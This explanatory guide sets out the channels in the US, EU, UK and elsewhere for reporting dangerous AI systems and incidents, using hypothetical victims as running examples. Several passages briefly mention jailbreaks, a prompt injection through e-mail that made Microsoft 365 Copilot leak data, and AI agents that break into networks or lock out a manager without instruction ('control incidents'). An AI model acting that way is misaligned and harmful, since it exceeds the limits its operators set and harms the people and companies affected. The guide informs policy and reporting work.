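Illinois's frontier-model law, SB 315, doesn't take effect until 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), so it can't be used to report incidents yet. It is unclear whether the law will give the public a way to report. California and New York will both take public reports because their laws explicitly require an office to provide a way to submit them. A law that only required developers to report would not give the public a new channel.

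In the meantime, an Illinois resident can use California's portal. Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 isn't expressly limited to developers based in California, so it may apply to companies elsewhere. For anything short of a critical safety incident, the Illinois attorney general's consumer-complaint form is a better option.

### Should incident reports be confidential?

Both states exempt critical safety incident reports from their public-records laws, whether a developer or a member of the public sent them. Journalists used public-records requests to obtain the FTC's complaints about ChatGPT, but Cal OES could refuse a similar request for these reports. The exemption doesn't restrict what the sender can say, so the night manager could still give the same account to a newspaper. It may not cover a report of something outside the definition of a critical safety incident, so someone who needs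 to stay anonymous is safer leaving out identifying details if the form allows it.

California's legislators justified the secrecy on the grounds that details in the reports could endanger the public or make it harder to respond to an incident. A report on how a model helped someone make a pathogen could help someone else do the same, and a description of how thieves stole a model's weights could expose a weakness that the company hasn't fixed.

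Confidentiality may also produce better reports. A developer has to report an incident, but it can choose how much detail to give, and it is more likely to be frank if competitors and opposing lawyers can't read the report. Contractors and business customers may worry about losing work if a developer recognizes them from a published report. Some accusations will also be wrong, and it is unfair to a company if an office publishes them before anyone has checked.

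The main argument for disclosure is that secrecy makes it very hard to tell whether the offices are doing their job. Cal OES could ignore every public report without breaking the law, and outsiders might never find out. People who use the same model also can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about. If the forklift agent locked out one manager, managers at other warehouses would want to know that week, and an anonymized summary sent to the Legislature months later would be of little use to them.

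The public may not learn much from the annual reports. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, an office may have to leave out nearly everything interesting to avoid identifying the companies. California legislators exempted the incident reports from the state's public records law, though they wrote in SB 53's findings that "public-facing information sharing" is a key way to increase transparency.

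It is easy to justify withholding technical details that could help an attacker, or the identity of anyone who asks for protection, but much harder to justify withholding the basic facts of an incident once the developer has fixed the problem. Similarly, security researchers often give a company time to repair a software flaw before they publish it. Neither state's exemption expires, so adding a time limit would probably take an amendment. But Cal OES could start publishing how many public reports it receives, reviews and passes on now, because nothing in SB 53 prevents it.

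## Do AI safety institutes and cybersecurity agencies take reports from the public?

The university researcher who found the shared flaw needs someone who can test it on four companies' models and contact all four. Government AI safety institutes, which evaluate advanced models, employ some of the people best able to do this, but the US institute doesn't advertise a way for the public to report a danger. Cybersecurity bodies do take reports from outsiders, but they deal mainly with break-ins and insecure software, so they are more useful to the researcher and the logistics company than to the worried sister or the father.

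### Can you report a dangerous model to CAISI?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in June 2025. Carvao (2025) read the change as a shift of emphasis from safety to secure innovation. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence", according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, and CAISI became CAISSI.

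NIST's main page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI. The center signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators and tests models for capabilities that could threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It might be interested in the flaw the researcher found if the dangerous instructions were about weapons, but a chatbot that feeds one man's delusions is well outside its usual work.

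The page has no form for reporting dangerous AI behavior, and the only contact it lists is for the media. Outsiders can reach CAISI in other ways, but none of them is meant for reports:

- NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* is for experts who want a job, a research visit or a collaboration.
- CAISI sometimes asks the public for comments on a policy question. When it did so in January 2026, the notice in the Federal Register (2026) warned that it would post relevant comments online without redaction, which makes this a terrible way to report an unfixed flaw.
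- NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) gives an e-mail address for questions and comments about its work on AI incidents. Anyone can write to it, but NIST doesn't promise to investigate what they send.

CAISI also can't order a company to hand over a model, fix it or withdraw it. The Commerce Department has stronger powers, such as export controls, but other offices use them. CAISI can test a model, tell the developer what it found and sometimes publish the results. It doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public, such as GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it assessed in 2026.

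This can work very well when the company is willing. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day. But CAISI had early access to the product and found the weaknesses itself. It has no comparable procedure for weaknesses that outsiders find.

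### What the June 2026 executive order changed

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on access to new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It called for a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

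The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified testing process. The order gives NIST only a consulting role and doesn't name CAISI. It also states that nothing in this part of the order authorizes mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

The framework may help officials find a dangerous ability before the public does, but it doesn't create a channel for people who find one afterwards. The order also gives nobody a right they could enforce against the government in court. Officials finalized the framework in August, but the White House had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether it covered problems users discover.

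Trump also ordered the Treasury Secretary to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its job is to work with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and confirm weaknesses in software and get patches to the people who need them. The order doesn't mention reports from the public or unsafe answers from chatbots.

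### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute is a research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models, studies how well their safeguards work and publishes much of its research. NIST lists joint work with the UK institute among CAISI's publications.

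Like CAISI, the institute isn't a regulator. It depends on companies' cooperation for access to unreleased models and can't order a company to change or recall one. Outsiders usually deal with it as job applicants, research partners or grant recipients. A researcher with a serious finding could write to the institute or its parent department, but it does research and advises the government rather than settling complaints.

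### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Software security has had a working system for outsider reports for decades. It is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it gives a company time to fix a weakness before the details become public. It usually goes like this:

1. *A finder reports the weakness.* The finder normally tells the vendor, the company that makes the product. If the vendor doesn't answer, or many vendors have the same problem, the finder can go to a coordinator such as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.
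2. *The coordinator reviews the report and contacts the vendors.* CERT/CC does this through an online platform called VINCE, where the finder, the vendors and its own staff can discuss the problem privately.
3. *A deadline runs.* CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after the first report, even if there is no fix. It can shorten or extend this period, for example if attackers are already using the weakness.
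4. *The coordinator publishes the details.* The weakness may get a CVE number, an identifier that lets everyone refer to the same problem, and users learn what to update.

CERT/CC can't fine anyone or order a recall, but the deadline puts pressure on the vendor because customers will soon read about the weakness whether or not the vendor has fixed it. CERT/CC decides which reports to handle this way, so the finder has no right to it.

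CERT/CC's main advantage for the researcher is that it can look beyond one company. In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, university threat analyst Lauren McIlvenny points out that a person who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking whether other vendors' models share it. Her institute has a team for AI security incidents, and VINCE can also receive reports through FLARE-AI, a reporting tool built for AI flaws.

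Researchers who test companies' models without permission take some legal risk. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it may not cover tests of what a chatbot will say rather than how secure it is.

### Which AI flaws fit the process?

Cybersecurity agencies are best suited to reports of flaws that let an attacker do something to a computer system. In 2025, for example, security researchers showed that a single e-mail could trick Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, into leaking a company's private data. The flaw let an attacker cross a boundary that should have protected the victim. Microsoft fixed it, and it got a CVE number, as other software flaws do.

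Jailbreaks, inputs that make a model ignore its safety rules, are a harder case because nobody's data leaks when a model explains something it should have refused to. But in April 2025 CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on chatbots from several companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Those jailbreaks closely resemble what the researcher found, so CERT/CC is probably the best place for that report.

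Harmful advice and manipulation usually don't fit the legal definition of an incident that federal agencies use. That definition, quoted in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, is mostly about the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability" of information and information systems. The brother's chatbot could tell him to stop taking his medication without leaking data, altering files or going offline. The definition also covers violations of acceptable use policies, so someone could argue that it includes answers the developer forbids. But those policies normally govern what people do with a system, and a security team would probably pass the complaint to someone else.

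There are practical obstacles too:

- A security weakness usually works every time under the same conditions, while a chatbot may give bad medical advice in one conversation out of a thousand.
- There may be no patch. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but the behavior may come back in the next version.
- Publication helps most when users have something to install. If a chatbot runs on its developer's servers, users can't fix it themselves, and publishing a working jailbreak too early helps people who want to misuse it.

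Some reports concern a model's dangerous abilities rather than its mistakes. If a model can design a pathogen, telling its developer may not be enough, because other models may soon be able to do the same. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed adapting the security process to handle such abilities. A government coordinator would receive evidence of them and pass the important reports to "defenders", meaning the agencies and companies that could prepare for them. For instance, a report that a model was good at attacking power grids could go to the people who protect the grids as well as to the developer. They also found that no part of the US government was clearly responsible for risks such as deception by a model, so a coordinator might not know whom to tell.

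### Reporting an attack to CISA

At the logistics company, an intruder used a stolen password to copy customer files. That is a more familiar kind of cyber incident, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. CISA takes reports of incidents, phishing, malware and vulnerabilities, and can offer analysis and support. It warns that reporting to CISA doesn't replace any report an organization owes to state agencies or the FBI.

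The company doesn't need to know which model the agent ran on. CISA revised its incident form in November 2026 to help analysts prioritize reports and spot attacks that may be linked (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). The form now includes more detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). If the same agent broke into three other companies in the same way, analysts would have a better chance of noticing.

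On November 30, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", tools that let AI agents carry out much of an attack. Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that CISA thinks these tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, but with the same methods and against the same weaknesses as before. The existing questions therefore still apply for anyone filing a report.

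Reporting to CISA is mostly voluntary for private companies. A pending rule would require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransomware payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). The rule was still awaiting White House review in November. It might cover a large logistics company, since transportation counts as critical infrastructure, but it wouldn't apply to members of the public.

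CISA can give binding cybersecurity orders to civilian federal agencies, but not to AI companies in general. It can help the logistics company get the intruder out, but it can't make a developer withdraw the model behind the attack.

### What if nobody told the agent to break in?

An AI agent may have broken into the network without anyone asking it to. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers this possibility under the term "control incident", which it defines as an incident in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information, and one event can be both.

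The three agencies ask developers to create channels where affected outsiders can report control incidents, to coordinate with affected parties, and to notify the government. These requests are sensible, but all ten practices are voluntary, and a company that can't tell whose agent attacked it doesn't know which developer's channel to use. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed, which seems right at least for a company in that position.

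### When does AI behavior become a crime report?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) takes online complaints from victims and people filing on their behalf. It received about 859,000 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion. Its analysts review complaints and pass them to FBI field offices or other law-enforcement agencies, which decide whether to investigate. IC3 doesn't reply to every complaint.

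IC3 handles reports about AI when someone may have used it to commit a crime. A scammer who clones your daughter's voice and asks you for bail money is committing fraud. Someone who uses an AI agent to log in with a stolen password has probably broken the federal computer-crime law, which punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. In the June executive order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize such cases, including those where people use AI agents to get data unlawfully.

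An agent that breaks in without instructions is harder to prosecute, because prosecutors can't charge software and may not be able to show that any person intended the break-in. The logistics company doesn't have to settle this before it files. The FBI can trace the agent with subpoenas and search warrants, which the company can't use, and it may not be clear until then whether a criminal was behind it. The company should report quickly because electronic evidence disappears over time, as NACD, an association of corporate directors, notes in its guidance.

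The other three reports don't belong at IC3. Bad advice from a chatbot or toy usually isn't a crime in itself, and neither is the flaw the researcher found. If the brother seems about to hurt himself or someone else, his sister should call 911 instead of filling in a form.

### Should AI safety institutes stay non-regulatory?

CAISI's lack of power is partly deliberate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. There is a good argument for this approach at an institute that tests models, because people are more candid with a body that can't fine them, as with the aviation safety reports that NASA collects. Cooperation can produce results like the quick repair of ChatGPT Agent. If CAISI could fine developers,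 they might stop letting it examine unreleased models. O'Brien and colleagues also found several disincentives to reporting dangerous capabilities to the government.

The opposing argument is that cooperation works only while companies want to cooperate. In September 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies signed a pact with Trump on controlling their models. He called the pact "morally binding", but TechSpot found no mention of penalties for breaking it. If a company ignores the researcher's warning, CAISI may have the expertise to show that the flaw is real, but it can't make the company act. The agencies with legal powers often lack people who could run the test. CAISI's mandate also includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, so someone with a complaint about an American company might reasonably wonder whether CAISI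 would welcome it.

The case for cooperation is a strong reason not to let CAISI fine the companies it tests, but it hardly justifies refusing reports from the public. CERT/CC has no power to punish vendors either, yet it takes reports from the public and sets a date for publishing the vulnerabilities. The National Transportation Safety Board can't order an airline to do anything, but when it sends a safety recommendation to the Transportation Department, the law requires the department to reply in writing within 90 days. CAISI could similarly check a well-documented report and send its findings to the FTC or a state attorney general. Congress or a state legislature would probably have to change the law to require those agencies to reply.

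## What must European authorities do with a complaint?

Anyone can complain to an authority that an AI system breaks the EU's AI Act, but the authority doesn't have to investigate or answer. Under the EU's older data-protection law, the authority must report progress to the person who complained within three months, and that person can go to court if it doesn't. But that law deals with the misuse of personal data, which is rarely what makes a chatbot dangerous.

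Suppose that the people behind the four sample reports live in the EU.

### What Article 85 requires

Article 85 of the AI Act, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, has applied since August 2, 2026. It lets any person or organization with "grounds to consider" that someone has infringed the Act complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that checks whether products, including AI systems, comply with EU law. Complainants don't need to have suffered harm themselves, so the sister can complain about what the chatbot told her brother.

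But she has to allege an infringement, and a dangerous system doesn't necessarily break the act. Her best argument probably rests on one of the nine banned practices listed in the European Commission's *AI Act*, which is exploiting a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the AI seriously distorts the person's behavior and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to cause it. It can apply even if the company didn't intend that effect. Her brother's illness may well count as a disability. But the company could reply that its chatbot flatters everyone and doesn't exploit his illness in particular, which is a decent defense unless its own data showed that ill users were the most affected.

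The authority must take her complaint "into account" in its surveillance work. Under the EU's product-surveillance regulation, this means two things:

- Authorities choose which products to check according to risk, and consumer complaints are one of the factors they must consider.
- They must have procedures for following up on complaints about risks or violations, according to *Organisation, activities and obligations of market surveillance authorities*.

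Neither rule sets a deadline or requires a reply. An authority has probably done its duty if it reads the sister's complaint, compares it with others and decides to investigate something else, but it has not if it deletes complaints unread. National law may add more, such as a right to a written answer. The European Commission's *Recital 170* gives the lawmakers' reason for this light duty, which is that EU and national law already provide effective remedies to people harmed by AI.

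The authority's duties become much stronger once it finds a problem. Under the regulation (European Union, 2024), an authority that finds a product liable to compromise users' health or safety must order the company to correct this "without delay". If the company doesn't, the authority must restrict the product or have it withdrawn or recalled. To investigate, it can demand documents and access to embedded software, inspect premises without warning, and buy products under a false identity to take them apart. It can use evidence in any format, so it can accept screenshots of a conversation.

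The authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to comment before it acts, and any order must state its exact grounds. The regulation doesn't give a complainant the right to comment or to see the authority's reasons for not acting.

### Which countries have named an authority?

EU countries had to name their authorities by August 2, 2025, and most missed the deadline. In March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By June 17, nine countries had named both types of authority that the act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had named none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Denmark still had no national supervisor or complaint route when the rules took effect in August, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej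 mangler* (2026).

These counts cover legal appointments, and a country can name an authority long before it opens a complaint form or hires anyone to read complaints. Slovenia is further along. *Obligations regarding other AI systems*, published by its regulator AKOS, explains the right to complain, although AKOS promises only to take complaints into account. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* notes that the Commission can start legal proceedings against a country that fails to appoint an authority. Those proceedings won't help anyone with an urgent complaint.

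### Which rules did the 2026 amendments delay?

In July 2026, the EU postponed the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, which would have been the basis for many complaints. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set two new dates:

- December 2, 2027, for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and biometric identification;
- August 2, 2028, for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product.

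Systems already on the market by those dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. So a job applicant who thinks an AI tool unfairly rejected her can complain today, but the authority may answer that the main rules for such tools don't apply yet.

The bans and most transparency rules do apply, including the rule that chatbots must tell users they are AI. A new ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on December 2, 2026. It also covers general image tools that lack reasonable safeguards. The law expects those safeguards to include correcting reported misuse, so a victim who has proof that the company ignored her report has a stronger case.

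The delay also affects serious incidents. The AI Act requires companies to report these to the authorities when a high-risk system leads to one of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The amendments didn't postpone companies' duty to report incidents, but that duty will apply to few cases until the high-risk rules start. Once they do, an authority that receives a company's report must take appropriate measures within seven days. A victim's complaint about the same event doesn't start that seven-day period. As in the US, it helps to write to the company as well, because its reporting deadline runs from when it becomes aware of the incident.

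### Why complaints about the big chatbots go to Brussels

The sister may not be able to use her national authority. Only the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels can enforce the AI Act against some of the most widely used systems. These include chatbots whose maker also developed the general-purpose model behind them, and AI built into very large platforms and search engines such as Instagram, TikTok and Google Search.

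This arrangement makes sense because a general-purpose model is the same in every member state, and 27 authorities could otherwise investigate it separately and reach different conclusions. Few of them could afford the staff to test it. But the division is hard for users to follow. If the brother used ChatGPT, his sister should write to Brussels, but if he used a small company's therapy app that runs on OpenAI's model, she should write to her national authority. The father should also write to his national authority, because the law leaves toys and certain other regulated products to the member states, along with AI used in critical infrastructure, banking and the courts. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the complaint form lists fewer of these exceptions than the law does.

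The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires an ordinary user to give her name and contact details, the country where the incident happened and a detailed description of the alleged infringement. She can also attach her conversations with the AI. She gets a reference number, and the AI Office will tell her if the complaint is outside its remit, but it doesn't promise to tell her what it decides. With her consent, it may pass the complaint to a national authority.

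Under the amended act, the AI Office "may" use its powers after receiving such a complaint. But when a national authority asks it to look into a suspected infringement, it must reply within four months, either saying that it will act or explaining why it won't. The sister could therefore also send her evidence to her national authority and ask it to make a request. The authority would first need "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect an infringement, and the AI Office would owe its answer to the authority rather than to her.

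### Who can complain about a model?

The tool doesn't accept complaints about model developers' duties, such as assessing and reducing the systemic risks of the most advanced models. This is a problem for the researcher, because the flaw they found is in four companies' models rather than in any one product.

Only "downstream providers", companies that build an AI system on someone else's model, can formally complain about those duties. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify, give reasons and provide enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. The maker of the talking toy could use this channel if it had licensed a model from a larger company, but the father couldn't.

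Downstream providers also have a limited right to a hearing. If the European Commission opens proceedings because of a downstream provider's complaint, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to let the provider express its views before it closes the proceedings without a penalty decision. The right doesn't apply if the Commission never opens proceedings. PPC Land notes that the Commission keeps the complaint for 10 years after closing the file, and that the model's developer may be able to read it. A small company that depends on that developer might reasonably decide not to complain.

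The researcher could try the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, and the Commission may then investigate. Nobody outside the panel can require it to consider a report, but its members could understand the researcher's evidence and are probably the best people in the EU system to approach. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, published in August 2026, says that the panel had only recently held its first meeting.

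### The whistleblower tool

In November 2025, the AI Office opened an anonymous channel for people with a professional connection to an AI company. According to Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, the channel covers developers' duties for their models, as well as AI systems that the office supervises directly. A contractor who tests models could probably use it, but the sister and the father couldn't.

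Whistleblowers get more feedback than ordinary complainants. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the office can handle the case. They should hear about any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has protected people who report AI Act violations from retaliation, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act*.

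The AI Office could offer similar deadlines to everyone. It would need more staff to answer a large number of weak complaints, but sending a short notice that it won't take a case further takes very little work.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The Commission's powers over model developers are much stronger than CAISI's. It can restrict access to a model in the EU and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). When it evaluates a model, it can require access to the weights and source code, and tell the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the Commission's testers are doing. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and initial evidence of an infringement.

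The AI Office has all the powers of a national authority over chatbots and other AI systems under its control. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to cooperate.

The AI Office began using its powers quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. There is no sign that public complaints prompted the requests.

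The office may not have enough people to look into many complaints. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The amended act entitles the office to "adequate resources" but sets no number. By October, the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

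### Data-protection complaints

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people much stronger rights against the authority that handles their complaint. Anyone who believes an organization has misused their personal data can complain free of charge to a data-protection authority, usually in the country where they live. The authority must investigate as far as appropriate. If it doesn't handle the complaint, or doesn't report on its progress or outcome within three months, the person can take the authority to court.

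The person can also challenge the authority's decision in court. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that national courts must fully review such decisions rather than only check that the authority dealt with the complaint. But the person can't insist on a particular punishment. The Court held in September 2024 that an authority that finds a violation doesn't have to impose a fine or another measure if none is necessary.

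However, the complaint has to concern the complainant's own data. The brother could complain if the company refused to give him a copy of his conversations or used what he had written about his illness without a legal basis. His sister couldn't complain in her own name about his data, but he could authorize a suitable non-profit group to complain for him. False statements about real people can also break the law. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's authority that ChatGPT had described a Norwegian man as the murderer of two of his children.

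Advice to stop taking medication doesn't obviously violate data-protection law, but an authority can sometimes use that law to act against a dangerous product. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered the maker of the companion chatbot Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally fragile people. It fined the company €5 million in April 2025. The Garante had acted on its own initiative after press reports, not in response to a complaint.

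### From complaint to decision: DeepSeek in Italy

The Garante acted much faster on DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that became hugely popular in January 2025:

1. *Late January.* Euroconsumers, a coalition of consumer groups, complained to the Garante about how DeepSeek handled personal data.
2. *January 28.* The Garante asked the two companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it to train the model. It gave them 20 days to answer.
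3. *January 30.* The companies had replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The Garante found this completely inadequate, ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data immediately and opened an investigation.

An Italian user who had filed a complaint on January 28 would have been entitled to an update by April 28, and the order came almost three months before that. The complaint may not have been the only reason for the order, since DeepSeek was widely in the news that week. The order was an emergency measure, not a final ruling, and it didn't concern whether the chatbot's answers were safe. In June 2025, Italy's competition and consumer authority began investigating a related problem, whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that the chatbot could generate false information. It closed the case in January 2026 after the companies promised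 better warnings.

The Garante could act alone because DeepSeek had no office in the EU. A complaint about a company with EU headquarters usually takes much longer. Suppose the brother lives in Vienna and the chatbot's maker has its EU headquarters in Dublin. He asks the company for his data on May 3, 2027, hears nothing for a month, and complains to the Austrian authority on June 7. That authority must update him by September 7, but the Irish authority leads the investigation. Under new rules that apply from April 2027, the lead authority generally has 15 months to reach a draft decision, and up to a year more in complex cases. He might wait until late 2028 or 2029. If the authorities reject his complaint, the Austrian authority must issue the rejection, so he can challenge it in Austria instead of hiring a lawyer in Ireland.

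### Complaints about platforms and products

The Digital Services Act covers online services that store or pass on what their users post. Under Article 53, a user can complain about such a service to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator where the user lives. The coordinator must assess the complaint and, where appropriate, send it to its counterpart in the country where the company is based. Both the user and the company have the right to be heard and to be told the complaint's status, but the law sets no deadline and doesn't guarantee the user a decision.

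The Digital Services Act fits a chatbot inside a social network fairly well, and the Commission used it against X over its chatbot Grok. A standalone chatbot is a harder case because it writes its own answers instead of hosting other people's. The Act is more useful against a platform that hosts illegal content. If the sister reports the content to the platform, it must tell her what it decided and how she can contest the decision.

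Product-safety law gives the father a better option, because toys already fall under the product-surveillance regulation and he doesn't have to wait for the AI Act's high-risk rules. The authority must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a five-year-old can be expected to ask a talking toy about matches. If the authority finds a serious risk that extends beyond its own country, it must alert the Commission immediately through the EU's rapid warning system.

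EU law also leaves more room than the CPSC does for finding a product unsafe because of its words. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied to consumer products since December 2024, requires authorities to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where relevant, and its preamble mentions mental health. From August 2030, a new toy regulation will require manufacturers to assess risks to children's mental health. Authorities must follow up consumers' complaints "as appropriate", and national law determines what they have to tell the father.

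### Which route gives an enforceable answer?

Of these routes, only a data-protection complaint gives an ordinary person an answer that EU law lets them enforce in court. Users who complain under the Digital Services Act get a hearing, but under the AI Act only downstream companies do. The Commission could improve this for chatbots by using its separate draft rules for the AI Office's proceedings about AI systems to give ordinary complainants a hearing and a reasoned reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* addresses those draft rules.

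Until then, the sister should probably combine two routes. Her brother can demand a copy of his data from the company and complain to the data-protection authority if he doesn't get it. His conversations and anything the company recorded about his state of mind would then be good evidence for a complaint to the AI Office. This only works if he is well enough to cooperate or someone else can legally act for him.

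The logistics company is in a different position because its customers' data was stolen. If the theft puts those customers at risk, the company must notify the data-protection authority, within 72 hours of learning of it where feasible. Its customers could then complain to the authority about the company's security and would have a right to an enforceable answer, even while whoever ran the AI agent remained unknown.

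## Who takes reports in the United Kingdom, Asia and elsewhere?

Outside the United States and the EU, few governments have set up a channel specifically for AI, so people mostly report dangerous systems to regulators of online content, personal data or consumer goods. The response they can expect varies widely by country. Australia's online-safety regulator can order a website to take material down after one person complains, but Britain's can't act on an individual complaint. In South Korea, anyone who complains to a ministry can expect an answer under a general law on petitions.

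### Which British regulator takes which report?

The UK AI Security Institute doesn't handle complaints, so where to send a report depends on the kind of harm:

| Regulator | What to report | What it owes the sender |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | Harmful online services | Nothing; it uses complaints as intelligence |
| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | Misuse of your own personal data | A response and an outcome |
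| Medicines regulator (MHRA), through the Yellow Card scheme | Medical devices, including medical AI | No right to a result; it looks for patterns |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards, with local Trading Standards | Unsafe consumer products | Follow-up "as appropriate" |

Only the ICO must respond to an individual's complaint. British data-protection law still resembles the EU's, so the brother could complain to the ICO if the chatbot's maker refused to give him a copy of his conversations. If the ICO didn't tell him about its progress or the outcome within three months, he could ask a tribunal to order it to do so. Since June 2026, the company has also had to acknowledge a data-protection complaint within 30 days.

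But people who complain to the ICO have weaker rights than they would in the EU, where courts must fully review an authority's decision. In 2023 the Court of Appeal in London ruled against Ben Delo, who had complained that the money-transfer company Wise withheld some of his data. The ICO had read the correspondence and told him that Wise had probably complied. The court held that this was enough, because the ICO must deal with every complaint but doesn't have to decide in each case whether the company broke the law.

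The Yellow Card scheme began in 1964, after the thalidomide disaster, so that doctors could report side effects of medicines. It now also takes reports from patients and relatives, and covers medical devices, including software. Like the FDA's MedWatch, it usually doesn't cover general-purpose chatbots, but the sister could use it to report an app sold to treat psychosis. She should also tell the manufacturer. Since June 2025, manufacturers have generally had 15 days to report a serious incident to the MHRA.

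In England and Wales, the father would normally call the Citizens Advice consumer helpline, which passes reports of unsafe products to Trading Standards. Officers there can stop sales of a dangerous toy, and the Office for Product Safety and Standards leads on problems of national importance. As in the EU, they must consider how children can be expected to use a toy, so they have more scope than the CPSC to act on what the toy says.

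### Why Ofcom doesn't act on individual complaints

Ofcom regulates broadcasting, telecoms and, under the Online Safety Act 2023, many online services. Anyone can complain through its website, but Ofcom tells people to contact the online service first. According to Ofcom's *Online complaints data* (2026), it can't investigate or respond to individual complaints about online services, but uses them to assess how well services protect their users.

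This arrangement is defensible, because the act regulates the systems that companies use to keep people safe, and a regulator that ruled on individual posts would have a worrying amount of control over what people can say. But it also means that a woman whose brother is seriously ill gets the same response as someone who reports a joke that annoyed them.

Few people seem to complain to Ofcom about AI. In response to a request for complaints containing words such as "chatbot", "ChatGPT" or "deepfake", Ofcom's *Complaints about AI* (2026) gives a total of 234 between November 2023 and May 2026. That figure probably overstates the number about dangerous chatbots, because the search terms would also catch complaints about fake videos on social media.

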